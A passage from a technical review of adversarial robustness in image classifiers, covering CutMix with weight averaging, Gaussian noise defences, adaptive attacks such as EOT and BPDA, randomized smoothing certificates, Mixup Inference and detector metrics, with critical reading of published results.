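where f(x) stands for the network's probabilities, x′ is an attacked version of x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The label appears only in the first term. The attacker looks for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the unattacked picture, whatever the label says. The constant β sets how much weight robustness gets relative to clean accuracy.

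### CutMix with averaged weights

By 2021, three papers had reported that augmentations beyond simple cropping did not make adversarially trained networks more robust. Sven Gowal and Timothy Mann co-wrote one of these papers and also the paper that found otherwise.

Rebuffi and colleagues first got much the same result. Their baseline was pad-and-crop, which adds four pixels to each side of a picture and cuts a random 32 by 32 square from the enlarged version. When they used CutMix instead, the best robust accuracy reached during training was about the same. After that peak, robust accuracy fell with pad-and-crop but held steady with CutMix.

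A steady network is a good candidate for weight averaging. After each training step, the program updates a running average θ′ of the network's weights θ:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

The decay rate τ controls how far back the average reaches. Rebuffi and colleagues used τ = 0.999, which reaches back roughly 1,000 updates, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 at their batch size of 512 images. Training continues with θ as usual, and only the finished classifier uses θ′.

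Their explanation is that averaging the weights works like combining the predictions of several networks, which is most useful when the networks are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. They found that snapshots of a network taken at different times had similar overall accuracy but disagreed about individual pictures. With robust overfitting, the later snapshots are worse than the earlier ones, so including them makes the average worse. CutMix keeps the later snapshots good enough to be worth including.

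The best decay rates for averaging fit this account. In Rebuffi and colleagues' tests, CutMix did best at 0.999, the highest rate they tried. Pad-and-crop did best at 0.9925, which averages over only about the last 133 updates, or little more than one pass through the data. Averaging improved Cutout, which also suffers from robust overfitting, by 2.05 points and CutMix by 3.14.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, all with weight averaging. The networks are Wide ResNets (WRN), whose names give their depth and width. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack's gradient attacks combined with another attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

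| Network | Pad-and-crop, clean | Pad-and-crop, robust | CutMix, clean | CutMix, robust | Robust gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 84.32% | 54.44% | 86.09% | 57.50% | 3.06 |
| WRN-34-10 | 84.89% | 55.13% | 86.18% | 58.09% | 2.96 |
| WRN-34-20 | 85.80% | 55.69% | 87.80% | 59.25% | 3.56 |
| WRN-70-16 | 86.02% | 57.17% | 87.25% | 60.07% | 2.90 |

The 60.07% result was a record for networks trained without outside data, 2.93 points above the previous best of 57.14%. That earlier network already used weight averaging, so averaging alone cannot explain the improvement. CutMix alone cannot explain it either, because without averaging it did about as well as pad-and-crop. CutMix adds about 3 points when both networks being compared use averaging, and averaging adds 3.14 points when both use CutMix. These figures can't be added together, because they describe the same gain, which appears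 only when CutMix and averaging are combined.

The comparison may slightly overstate CutMix's advantage. All the networks in the table use τ = 0.999, the best rate for CutMix but not for pad-and-crop, so pad-and-crop would probably have come somewhat closer with its own best rate. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained only two networks for each setting. Still, the gain is similar at all four network sizes and also appears in other tests. Under an L2 budget of 128/255, the largest network's robust accuracy rose from 74.50% to 76.66%. On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy rose from 30.62% to 33.24% and its clean accuracy from 59.65% to 65.76%.

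Among the other augmentations, Mixup raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 by only 0.91 points, and AutoAugment and RandAugment, which combine changes to colour and geometry, lowered it. Rebuffi and colleagues think that augmentations for adversarial training need to preserve the fine detail of a photograph. Cutout and CutMix leave this detail intact everywhere except at the edges of the patch.

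### When the network is small

The smallest network in the table has 36 million weights. Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) report in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* that the same method is less attractive on ResNet-18, which is smaller. CutMix raised that network's robust accuracy by 1.76 points but lowered its accuracy on unattacked images by 2.55 points.

Addepalli and colleagues explain this with a bound from the theory of learning on one kind of data and testing on another:

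test error ≤ error on augmented pictures + ½ · d + λ

Here d measures how much the augmented pictures differ from the test pictures, and λ is the lowest combined error that a single network of the given kind could achieve on both. More varied training pictures reduce overfitting, which helps lower the first term, but they also increase d. A small network has a larger λ because it has less capacity to handle both kinds of picture. Adversarial training uses more of that capacity, since the network must also give stable answers for inputs close to each picture.

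They also argue that d matters more for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. The network's later layers may represent an augmented photograph of a dog much like any other photograph of a dog, even though its pixel values are quite different. Attacks change the pixel values, so training on attacked augmented pictures may prepare the network poorly for attacks on test pictures.

In experiments by Addepalli and colleagues, training with AutoAugment reduced robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11% on ResNet-18 and from 55.58% to 53.99% on WRN-34-10, although clean accuracy hardly changed. Their remedy, DAJAT, trains on a simple and a heavily augmented version of each picture at once. The two versions share most of the network but have separate batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside it. The training loss also penalises the network for giving different answers to the two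 versions. At test time, the network uses only the batch-normalisation layers for simple pictures. They report better robust accuracy and much better clean accuracy with DAJAT, so a network can benefit from strong augmentation even when adding it directly lowers robust accuracy.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, compared the two points in the adversarial training loop where CutMix can be applied. They trained ResNet-20, a small network, on CIFAR-10 with seven-step PGD and tested it at a perturbation size of 8/255. They cut the learning rate three times, starting halfway through training, and don't mention weight averaging in their description of the set-up.

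| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | BIM, 20 steps | C&W, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 74.91% | 47.93% | 42.13% | 42.15% | 40.64% |
| Attack, then CutMix | 72.15% | 45.84% | 40.61% | 40.55% | 44.14% |
| CutMix, then attack | 62.63% | 42.95% | 40.72% | 40.75% | 48.35% |

Under FGSM, PGD and BIM, both CutMix networks are less accurate than the one without mixing. Under PGD and BIM the gap is about 1.5 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance because the unaugmented ResNet-20's accuracy under PGD ranges from 42.1% to 43.1% across experiments in the same paper. The drop in clean accuracy is much clearer, at 2.8 points when CutMix comes after the attack and 12.3 when it comes before.

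The C&W column shows the opposite, with a gain of up to 7.7 points. But an attacker can choose the attack, so each network should be judged by its worst result, and these are nearly equal at 40.64%, 40.55% and 40.72%. The C&W results are also odd elsewhere in the paper. Removing a little fine detail from the images raised accuracy under C&W from 39.8% to 61.1%, but changed accuracy under PGD by less than a point.

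Huang and colleagues conclude that mixing clean pictures before attacking them gives more robustness than mixing attacked ones. For CutMix, the evidence comes almost entirely from the C&W results, since the two orders differ by only 0.1 points under PGD and the ranking reverses under FGSM. They explain the lack of improvement by analysing pictures as sums of coarse and fine patterns. Adversarially trained networks rely mainly on the coarse patterns, and CutMix and Mixup do nothing in particular to encourage this.

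The results of Huang and colleagues are consistent with those of Rebuffi and colleagues, who also found no gain from CutMix without averaging. Huang and colleagues also trained a small network for 120 passes through the data, compared with 400 for Rebuffi and colleagues, so it had less opportunity to overfit. If CutMix helps mainly by preventing robust overfitting, a network that barely overfits gains little from it and still has to learn from harder pictures.

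### Flips, crops and how often to mix

Most tests of CutMix also flip or crop the images, which makes it difficult to tell what CutMix itself contributes. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) separated the two by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with CutMix alone, with classical augmentation alone (crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes) and with both. They also varied the share of training images that CutMix altered, from 10% to 100%. They did not use adversarial training, so the results bear on it only indirectly.

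The main tests used 100 steps of PGD with an L∞ budget of 1/255 or an L2 budget of 0.1. CutMix alone improved clean accuracy but made networks easier to attack than networks trained without augmentation, and robustness fell further as CutMix altered more images. Networks trained with both CutMix and classical augmentation (flips and crops) were more robust than unaugmented ones. But networks trained with classical augmentation alone were more robust still, so the gain seems to come from the classical augmentation.

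This may explain part of the disagreement between earlier studies of CutMix, since the gain measured against an unaugmented network includes the effect of flips and crops. It doesn't explain the gain Rebuffi and colleagues measured, because their baseline already included cropping.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues offer two further measurements as explanations. The first is roughness, the share of random points at a fixed distance from a picture where the network's prediction changes. CutMix and Mixup both increased it, and rougher networks were generally easier to attack. The second compares augmented pictures with two sets of artificial pictures, one built from patterns that a robust network uses and the other from patterns that only a fragile network uses. The nearest neighbour was in the fragile set for 54% of CutMix pictures, 13% of classically augmented pictures, and 16% of pictures when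 the two augmentations were combined. These are correlations across a handful of methods, so they suggest a cause but don't establish it.

The budget was deliberately very small because larger ones left no differences to measure. At 8/255, the attack fooled all of these networks on nearly every image, so without adversarial training, the details of augmentation make no practical difference at that budget.

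None of these studies shows whether adversarial training works better when CutMix alters only some of the pictures, as it might for a small network. Rebuffi and colleagues varied the patch size and found that the best size depended on whether they averaged the weights, but they did not report varying how many pictures CutMix alters.

### Gaussian noise with adversarial training

There is less evidence about adding Gaussian noise to adversarial training, and there is little geometric reason to expect much benefit at ordinary perturbation budgets. An L∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image about 35 times as far along a linear classifier's weight vector as noise with σ = 0.05 typically does. A network already trained on the larger shift learns almost nothing more about that direction from the smaller one.

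Roshan (2026), in *A Multi-Model Hybrid Defense Approach Against White-box Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network intrusion detection system, which classifies traffic records as normal or malicious, with both adversarial examples and Gaussian noise. The argument for adding noise resembles the one that Zantedeschi and colleagues made in 2017, that noise covers directions which adversarial training misses.

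| Attack | Accuracy before the defence | Accuracy with noise and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 26.49% | 96.57% |
| C&W | 49.61% | 89.20% |

These large improvements come from both defences together, so they do not show how much the noise contributed. The study targeted FGSM and C&W, and its figures do not indicate accuracy under BIM or PGD.

The attacks were also very small, with values of ε and of C&W's confidence setting between 0.0001 and 0.0009. If the features run from 0 to 1, the largest ε is about 1/35 of 8/255. In a record with 100 such features, an L∞ attack of that size could move the input to a linear classifier by at most 0.009 in the direction of the classifier's weights, less than a fifth of the typical movement from noise with σ = 0.05. Noise could plausibly provide much of the defence here, for the same reason that it did better on small greyscale pictures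 than on CIFAR-10.

Traffic data raises a further difficulty because many of its features, unlike pixel values, can't vary freely. Some can only be 0 or 1, some stand for categories, and many depend on one another. The review *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (2021) points out that FGSM gives binary features values that are neither 0 nor 1. No real traffic could produce such a record. High accuracy on these examples may therefore be weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who has to send working traffic, and even weaker evidence of robustness to attacks on images.

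### A precomputed attack as an augmentation

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into attacking the network again after every update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Many*, try to avoid this by preparing the attack in advance. They train a second network, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA), to produce harmful changes to images. They train it against a classifier whose weights they reset at random before every pass through the data, so that the augmenter can't specialise in one set of weights. They then freeze the augmenter and use it like any other augmentation.

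Wang and colleagues compare UAA with CutMix and nine other augmentations on three datasets, all without adversarial training. They include adversarial training in only one comparison, as a competing method, and never combine it with CutMix or UAA. The table shows the adversarial training results for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 beside those for plain training and CutMix. The augmenter's perturbation budget was 0.03, close to 8/255.

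| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.13% | 4.60% | 0.43% | – |
| CutMix | 90.55% | 23.43% | 4.89% | – |
| UAA and RandAugment | 91.36% | 46.93% | 33.61% | 2 h 2 min |
| UAA, random erasing and AugMix | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 6 h 59 min |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% | 10 h 43 min |

CutMix raised accuracy by 19 points under FGSM and 4 under PGD, so it again looks far better against a single-step attack than against a multi-step one. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it raised accuracy under FGSM from 38.78% to 62.26% but lowered accuracy under PGD from 9.78% to 5.35%.

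The row for adversarial training is hard to accept because the network scores 19 points higher under PGD than under FGSM, a known sign of a failing attack. Wang and colleagues say a high score under PGD is expected because the network trained on the same ten-step attack, but Mądry and colleagues' network also trained on PGD and still did worse under PGD than under FGSM. The result suggests a mismatch between the two attacks or a fault in one of them. Either problem would also affect the other rows.

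The figures for UAA would be remarkable, if they hold up, for a method that never attacks the network it is training. But Wang and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and their networks use soft labels, which can make gradient attacks look weaker than they are. Adding soft labels to RandAugment alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 6.37% to 43.48%, while accuracy under PGD reached only 22.11%.

They also tried CutMix with and without its mixed labels. Accuracy under FGSM was 21.14% with mixed labels and 14.52% without, compared with 4.60% for plain training. This suggests that the patches give some protection against a one-step attack even without mixed labels. The comparison needs repeating, though, because the clean and robust figures for CutMix with mixed labels are identical to those for Mixup and differ from the CutMix figures elsewhere in the paper.

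### Generated images and the current leaderboard

In the same year, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) beat the CutMix record by enlarging the training set with pictures from a diffusion model, which learns to produce new pictures by removing noise step by step. The diffusion model learned only from CIFAR-10's training pictures, so the method still used no outside data. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 63.58% at 8/255, 3.5 points above the best result with CutMix.

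Combining generated pictures with conventional augmentation raised the figure to 64.20%. This gain of 0.6 points is far smaller than the 2.9 that CutMix added to pad-and-crop, probably because both methods address the same shortage of varied training pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues found that pictures made with CutMix, Cutout and Mixup stay close to the training pictures they come from, which limits how much a network can learn from them about new pictures. A generative model can produce whole pictures that are not in the training set.

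The leading networks have since gone much further in this direction. In April 2026, the first-placed CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. It was a larger network, a WRN-94-16, trained with 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times as many images as in CIFAR-10's own training set. The second-placed network has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, which Bunzel lists as the best. But it adds an operation to an adversarially trained network, and an attack that approximates the gradient through that operation reduced its accuracy to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the first-placed network on RobustBench was a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, with 42.66% robust accuracy. The best CutMix network of 2021 had the same architecture and reached 32.43%.

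The leaderboard's notes on both leading networks mention the synthetic pictures but not CutMix, though the developers may also have used it. Either way, generated pictures have replaced CutMix, which in 2021 was the main way to give adversarial training more varied data. CutMix still requires the least computation, since it needs neither a generative model nor hundreds of millions of extra pictures. Its gain of about 3 points is well supported for a large network with averaged weights and no generated data.

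## Adding noise when the classifier is used

Adversarial training and both augmentations change a network during training, but a defender can also add Gaussian noise to the pictures a trained network classifies. Papers often use the same words for three different defences that use noise. Adding noise only in training, as Gaussian augmentation does, produces a network that always gives the same answer for the same picture. Preprocessing adds one random sample of noise to each incoming picture and classifies the result. Voting classifies many noisy copies of the picture and returns the most common answer, and it is the only one of the three with a proof of robustness.

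### One noisy copy of each picture

Preprocessing with random noise relies on the adversarial change being fragile enough for the noise to break. This can achieve little for the linear classifier from earlier sections, which has 3,072 inputs and weights of size 0.01. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 lowers a picture's score from 0.9 to about −0.06. Noise with σ = 0.05 then moves the score by about 0.03 in a random direction, so it restores the correct answer only about once in 100 tries.

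Noise works much better against an attack that stops as soon as the prediction changes. Such an attack leaves the score just below zero, and noise pushes it back above zero almost half the time. But the attacker can easily respond by pushing the score a little lower.

An attacker who knows about the noise can also plan for it. The network's loss is now random, but its average is not, and the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

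∇ₓ E[L(θ, x + δ, y)] = E[∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ, y)],  δ ~ N(0, σ²)

At each step, the attacker might draw 30 samples of noise, compute a gradient for each and follow the mean. Averaging 30 gradients reduces the random variation caused by the noise by a factor of about 5.5. Researchers call this method expectation over transformation (EOT). It works for any random preprocessing that has a gradient. Gaussian noise is especially easy to handle because it is simply added to the image, so the gradient with respect to the noisy image is also the gradient with respect to the original.

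Pawlicki and Choraś (2021), in *Preprocessing Pipelines including Block-Matching Convolutional Neural Network for Image Denoising*, used noise as preprocessing for re-identification, the task of recognising the same person in different pictures. They call it Gaussian data augmentation, although they add it at test time without retraining the network on it. Their classifier was a ResNet-50 pretrained on faces, which they used to distinguish 14 celebrities. They removed the pictures it misclassified, so accuracy started at 100%, and attacked the rest with up to 100 steps of PGD at ε = 4 on the 0–255 scale.

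| Preprocessing | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| None | 21.1% |
| JPEG compression | 92.6% |
| Denoising network | 90.5% |
| JPEG, Gaussian noise and denoising network | 92.6% |
| The same three with spatial smoothing | 90.5% |
| The same four with total variance minimisation | 36.8% |

The denoising network is a second network that removes noise from pictures, and total variance minimisation rebuilds a picture from a random subset of its pixels. The best combination includes Gaussian noise, but JPEG compression without noise does equally well, and each gives 88 correct answers out of 95. Pawlicki and Choraś give no result for noise alone, so their study offers no evidence that noise helped.

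They also computed the attack on the undefended network and applied the preprocessing afterwards. They acknowledge that an attacker with full knowledge of the system might get around such defences. The undefended network's 21.1% accuracy is high for 100 steps of white-box PGD, which suggests the attack was not very strong.

*FENCEBOX* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2020), a larger comparison, did include an attack that took the noise into account. It tested 15 kinds of preprocessing on Inception V3, a standard ImageNet network, using 100 pictures that the network classified correctly. Every attack was targeted, meaning it was designed to make the network output one particular wrong class.

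For BIM, C&W and PGD, they applied the preprocessing only after the attack had finished. They also ran BPDA, the adaptive attack described earlier, and applied the preprocessing again in every round. BPDA computes the gradient as if the preprocessing changed nothing, which gives the exact gradient for added noise.

| Preprocessing | No attack | BIM | C&W | PGD | BPDA, 50 rounds | BPDA, up to the budget |
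|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 94% | 89% | 64% | 76% | 31% | 26% |
| Random cropping | 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% | 82% | 75% |
| Fewer colour levels | 92% | 82% | 61% | 62% | 0% | 0% |

Gaussian noise has the best score of all 15 methods under BIM. PGD and BPDA had the same L2 budget, so the drop from 76% under PGD to 26% under BPDA mainly shows the effect of an attacker taking the noise into account. The budget was large, at a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per colour value, which is an L2 norm of about 26 for an image of this size.

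The 26% accuracy is probably still too high, for two reasons. BPDA reached its chosen class on 39% of the pictures, and the network misclassified another 35% as something else, so an attack aimed at any wrong answer would probably do better. The attack also used only one sample of noise per round. Qiu and colleagues ran EOT, with 30 samples per step, against a defence that randomly distorts the picture along a grid, and that defence kept 9% accuracy, compared with 52% under BPDA. They did not run EOT against Gaussian noise.

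The amount of noise in this test is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues list standard deviations from 0.0005 to 0.005, or at most 1.3 on the 0–255 pixel scale. That seems too little noise to lower accuracy on clean pictures by 6 points. If the figures are variances, the standard deviation ran from about 6 to 18 on the same scale.

### The smoothed classifier

A vote over many noisy copies is a different kind of defence because it replaces the network with a new classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f and define the smoothed classifier g as

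g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + δ) = c),  δ ~ N(0, σ²)

Suppose the base classifier assigns noisy copies of x to class A with probability p_A, and to the runner-up class B with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer for every picture within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Two earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same vote.

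For example, take σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28,

R ≈ 0.125 × 2.56 ≈ 0.32

No attacker can alter the majority answer with a change whose Euclidean length is below 0.32. Gradient masking can't inflate this figure, because computing it doesn't involve running an attack.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one centred on the original picture and one on the attacked picture. If the attacker moves the picture by a distance r that is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so most of the vote stays the same. The attacker gains most if the base classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the move. Even then, class A keeps a probability of at least

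Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ)

In the example, class A's smallest possible share falls to 81% after a move of 0.1, 69% after 0.2 and 53% after 0.3. Class B's largest possible share rises in the same way, and the two shares are equal after a move of 0.32.

If a network misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies and all the errors go to one class, then p_A = 1 − μ and p_B = μ, so R = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). This is Ford and colleagues' formula for the distance to the nearest error. An ordinary network can still have a small region of errors closer than that, but a region too small for random noise to hit has almost no effect on a vote over noisy copies.

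Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier gives back the same classifier, with the certified radius R equal to the input's true distance from the boundary. Voting therefore helps only when the base classifier's boundary is irregular.

They also show that nobody can certify a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone, because some base classifier with those probabilities would fail just beyond R. A small radius does not mean that an adversarial example exists nearby, because a particular smoothed network may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. For example, they construct one that gives the same answer for every input but whose certified radius at one input is as close to zero as they like.

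### Sampling and abstention

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use one procedure to make predictions and another to certify them.

To predict, the program classifies n noisy copies of the input and counts the votes for the two leading classes. It then calculates the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven. If that probability is at most α, set to 0.001, the program returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains. With 100 copies divided between two classes, the winner needs at least 67 votes. The chance of returning a class other than the most common one across all possible noise is at most α.

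Certification takes more work:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess for A.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound in place of p_A. Otherwise abstain.

The last step assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single runner-up class, so p_B = 1 − p_A. Cohen and colleagues found that most of them usually do, so the assumption makes little difference.

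The number of copies strongly affects the radius. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies fall in class A, the lower bound is about 0.897, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.316, almost the same as with exact probabilities. If 90 of 100 copies fall in class A, the lower bound is only about 0.776, and the radius is 0.19.

Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified. Even if all 100,000 copies fall in one class, the program can certify only that p_A is above about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. At σ = 0.25, the largest radius it can certify is therefore 0.95, even if the classifier is robust to larger perturbations.

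On the graphics card that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one CIFAR-10 picture took 15 seconds and one ImageNet picture 110 seconds. At that speed, CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures take about 42 hours. Prediction needs far fewer noisy copies than certification. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, 100 copies took 0.15 seconds and gave 65% accuracy with 12% abstentions, while 10,000 copies gave 69% accuracy with 1% abstentions.

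An attacker can exploit the abstentions. A change within the certified radius cannot alter which class has the majority, but it may make the vote very close. In the worst case of the earlier example, a change of length 0.3 leaves class A with 53% of the votes, and a prediction from 100 copies would then almost always abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a stricter version of the theorem could also certify a margin of victory.

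### Why the base classifier needs noisy training

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one trained without noise. But it guarantees only that the answer stays the same, and a classifier trained without noise will often give the wrong answer, because its training included no pictures like the noisy copies. With σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 picture lies about 13.9 from the original, more than 40 times the certified radius in the example.

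Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ that they use for the vote. They justify this by the aim of making the classifier likely to label noisy copies of each training picture correctly. In place of whether a copy is classified correctly, they use the probability that the network gives the correct class, and they want to raise the logarithm of its average over the noise. The average of the logarithm is a lower bound on that quantity. Minimising the ordinary cross-entropy loss on noisy pictures raises the bound, because the loss is the bound's negative.

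Gaussian augmentation is much better suited to smoothing than to defending a single prediction, because it lowers the classifier's average error on noisy inputs, and the smoothed classifier's guarantee depends only on that error.

### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Abstentions count as errors. Unlike robust accuracy measured under attack, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, apart from a chance of up to 0.1% per image that sampling error makes the certificate wrong.

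Cohen and colleagues measured these figures for a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10:

| σ | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy on clean pictures, from 83% at σ = 0.12 to 47% at σ = 1.00. The zeros are for radii above 3.8σ, the largest the sampling allows.

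With a ResNet-50 tested on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. The corresponding accuracies on clean images were 67%, 57% and 44%, compared with the 76.3% that Yun and colleagues reported for a ResNet-50 with standard training. At the time, no other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

These results date from 2019, so they don't show the best certified accuracy now available. They are also much lower than the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack, which averages 76.36% at an L2 budget of 0.5 on the leaderboard that Bunzel analysed. But most of the leaderboard's networks are newer, and a stronger attack could still lower their scores.

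### From L2 to L∞

The certificate covers L2 changes, while most of the attacks in earlier sections have L∞ budgets. Such an attack can move a picture by up to ε√n, so an L2 radius of R covers every L∞ attack with a budget below

ε = R/√n

For the example with R = 0.32 and a CIFAR-10 image, that is 0.32/55.4 ≈ 0.0058, or about 1.5/255. The usual budget of 8/255 is more than five times as large.

Certifying a prediction against all L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 would take an L2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.25, the number of samples caps the radius below that, and with σ = 1.00, the base classifier would have to put about 96% of noisy copies in the correct class. Certified accuracy was 14% at a radius of 1.5, so it could be no higher at 1.74. Rebuffi and colleagues' best network with CutMix and adversarial training had 60.07% accuracy under attack at 8/255, but without a guarantee.

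Cohen and colleagues prove that, if only p_A and p_B are known, Gaussian smoothing can guarantee the prediction against exactly the changes inside an L2 ball of radius R. A better calculation from the same vote therefore could not extend the guarantee to an L∞ budget whose corners lie outside that ball.

Higher resolution doesn't help either. Cohen and colleagues observe that larger pictures remain recognisable under more noise. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels halves the noise, so a picture with twice the width and height can take twice the σ and have twice the certified radius. But it also has four times as many values, which doubles √n, so the L∞ guarantee stays the same.

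### Mixing pictures at test time

Mixing also has a test-time version. Mixup Inference, which Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019) designed for networks trained with Mixup, blends the incoming picture x with a randomly chosen clean picture x_s:

x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x_s

It repeats this with different clean pictures and averages the network's predictions over all the blends, of which there were 30 in the experiments. In the MI-OL version, the clean pictures come from classes other than the one the network first predicted.

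Blending shrinks the attacker's change by the factor λ. With λ = 0.5, a change of 8/255 becomes 4/255. But it shrinks the original picture by the same factor, so in a linear classifier the attack remains just as strong relative to the evidence for the correct class. Pang and colleagues rely on the assumption that Mixup training makes the network nearly linear between clean pictures, while the effect of an adversarial change is not linear and weakens when the change shrinks or is added to a different picture.

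The test used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ budget of 8/255, and included Gaussian noise averaged over 30 copies for comparison. Each method's settings were chosen to give similar accuracy on clean images. Interpolated adversarial training combines adversarial training with Mixup.

| Training | Added at test time | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Nothing | 93.8% | 3.6% | 3.1% |
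| Mixup | Gaussian noise | 84.4% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Mixup | Random cropping and resizing | 83.3% | 31.2% | 28.3% |
| Mixup | MI-OL | 83.9% | 26.1% | 18.3% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | Nothing | 89.7% | 46.7% | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | Gaussian noise | 84.7% | 55.6% | 53.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial training | MI-OL | 84.2% | 64.5% | 63.3% |

On the Mixup network, averaging over noisy copies lowers clean accuracy by 9.4 points and raises accuracy under 200-step PGD by only 5.7 points. That network was not trained on noise, a condition Cohen and colleagues warn about. MI-OL gains more than noise on both networks, though random cropping outperforms MI-OL on the Mixup network.

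In all these tests, the attacker ignored the test-time step and attacked the network alone. Pang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averages the changes computed for several random blends at each step, and they report that Mixup Inference still improved robustness. But *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) retested Mixup Inference as one of thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them. Based on its attack on another randomised defence, it concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence that has no principled reason to use it. Randomized smoothing has such a reason because its guarantee depends on the noise.

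## Detecting attacked inputs from an augmented classifier's outputs

The defences described so far are meant to make a network classify attacked pictures correctly. A detector only has to flag attacked pictures, not classify them. Many detectors use signals from the classifier, such as its confidence or which of its units are active, so changing how the classifier is trained also changes these signals. Noise training or CutMix could therefore make attacks easier to detect even if the classifier still gets most attacked pictures wrong.

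### Other meanings of "detection"

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs unlike the training data, whether or not anyone attacked them. A classifier trained only on animals, for example, should flag a photo of a tractor. An attacked photo of a dog still shows a dog, so a system that reliably flags tractors may miss it.

In object detection, which means finding objects in a picture and drawing boxes around them, and in the network intrusion detection that Roshan studied, "detection" is the model's ordinary task, not a defence against adversarial examples. Yun and colleagues report that starting from a CutMix-trained network raised the score of Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, from 75.6 to 76.7, but this result has no bearing on attacks. Roshan's accuracy figures give the share of traffic records classified correctly, not the share of attacks flagged.

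### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score s for each input and flags the input if the score is above a threshold t. Its true positive rate is the share of attacked inputs x′ that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs x that it flags by mistake:

TPR(t) = P(s(x′) > t),  FPR(t) = P(s(x) > t)

Lowering the threshold raises both rates. Plotting one against the other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it, called the AUROC, summarises the detector's performance in one number. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for guessing. Below 50%, the score tends to rank clean inputs above attacked ones.

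The AUROC also includes thresholds that nobody would use, such as one that flags half of all clean inputs, so papers often add a figure for a single threshold. In out-of-distribution detection, a common choice is the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate. The "positives" are the normal pictures, so this is the share of unfamiliar pictures that the detector flags when it wrongly flags 5% of normal ones.

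A false-alarm rate of 5% is high if attacks are rare. If a share π of all inputs are attacked, the share of alarms that are correct is

π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

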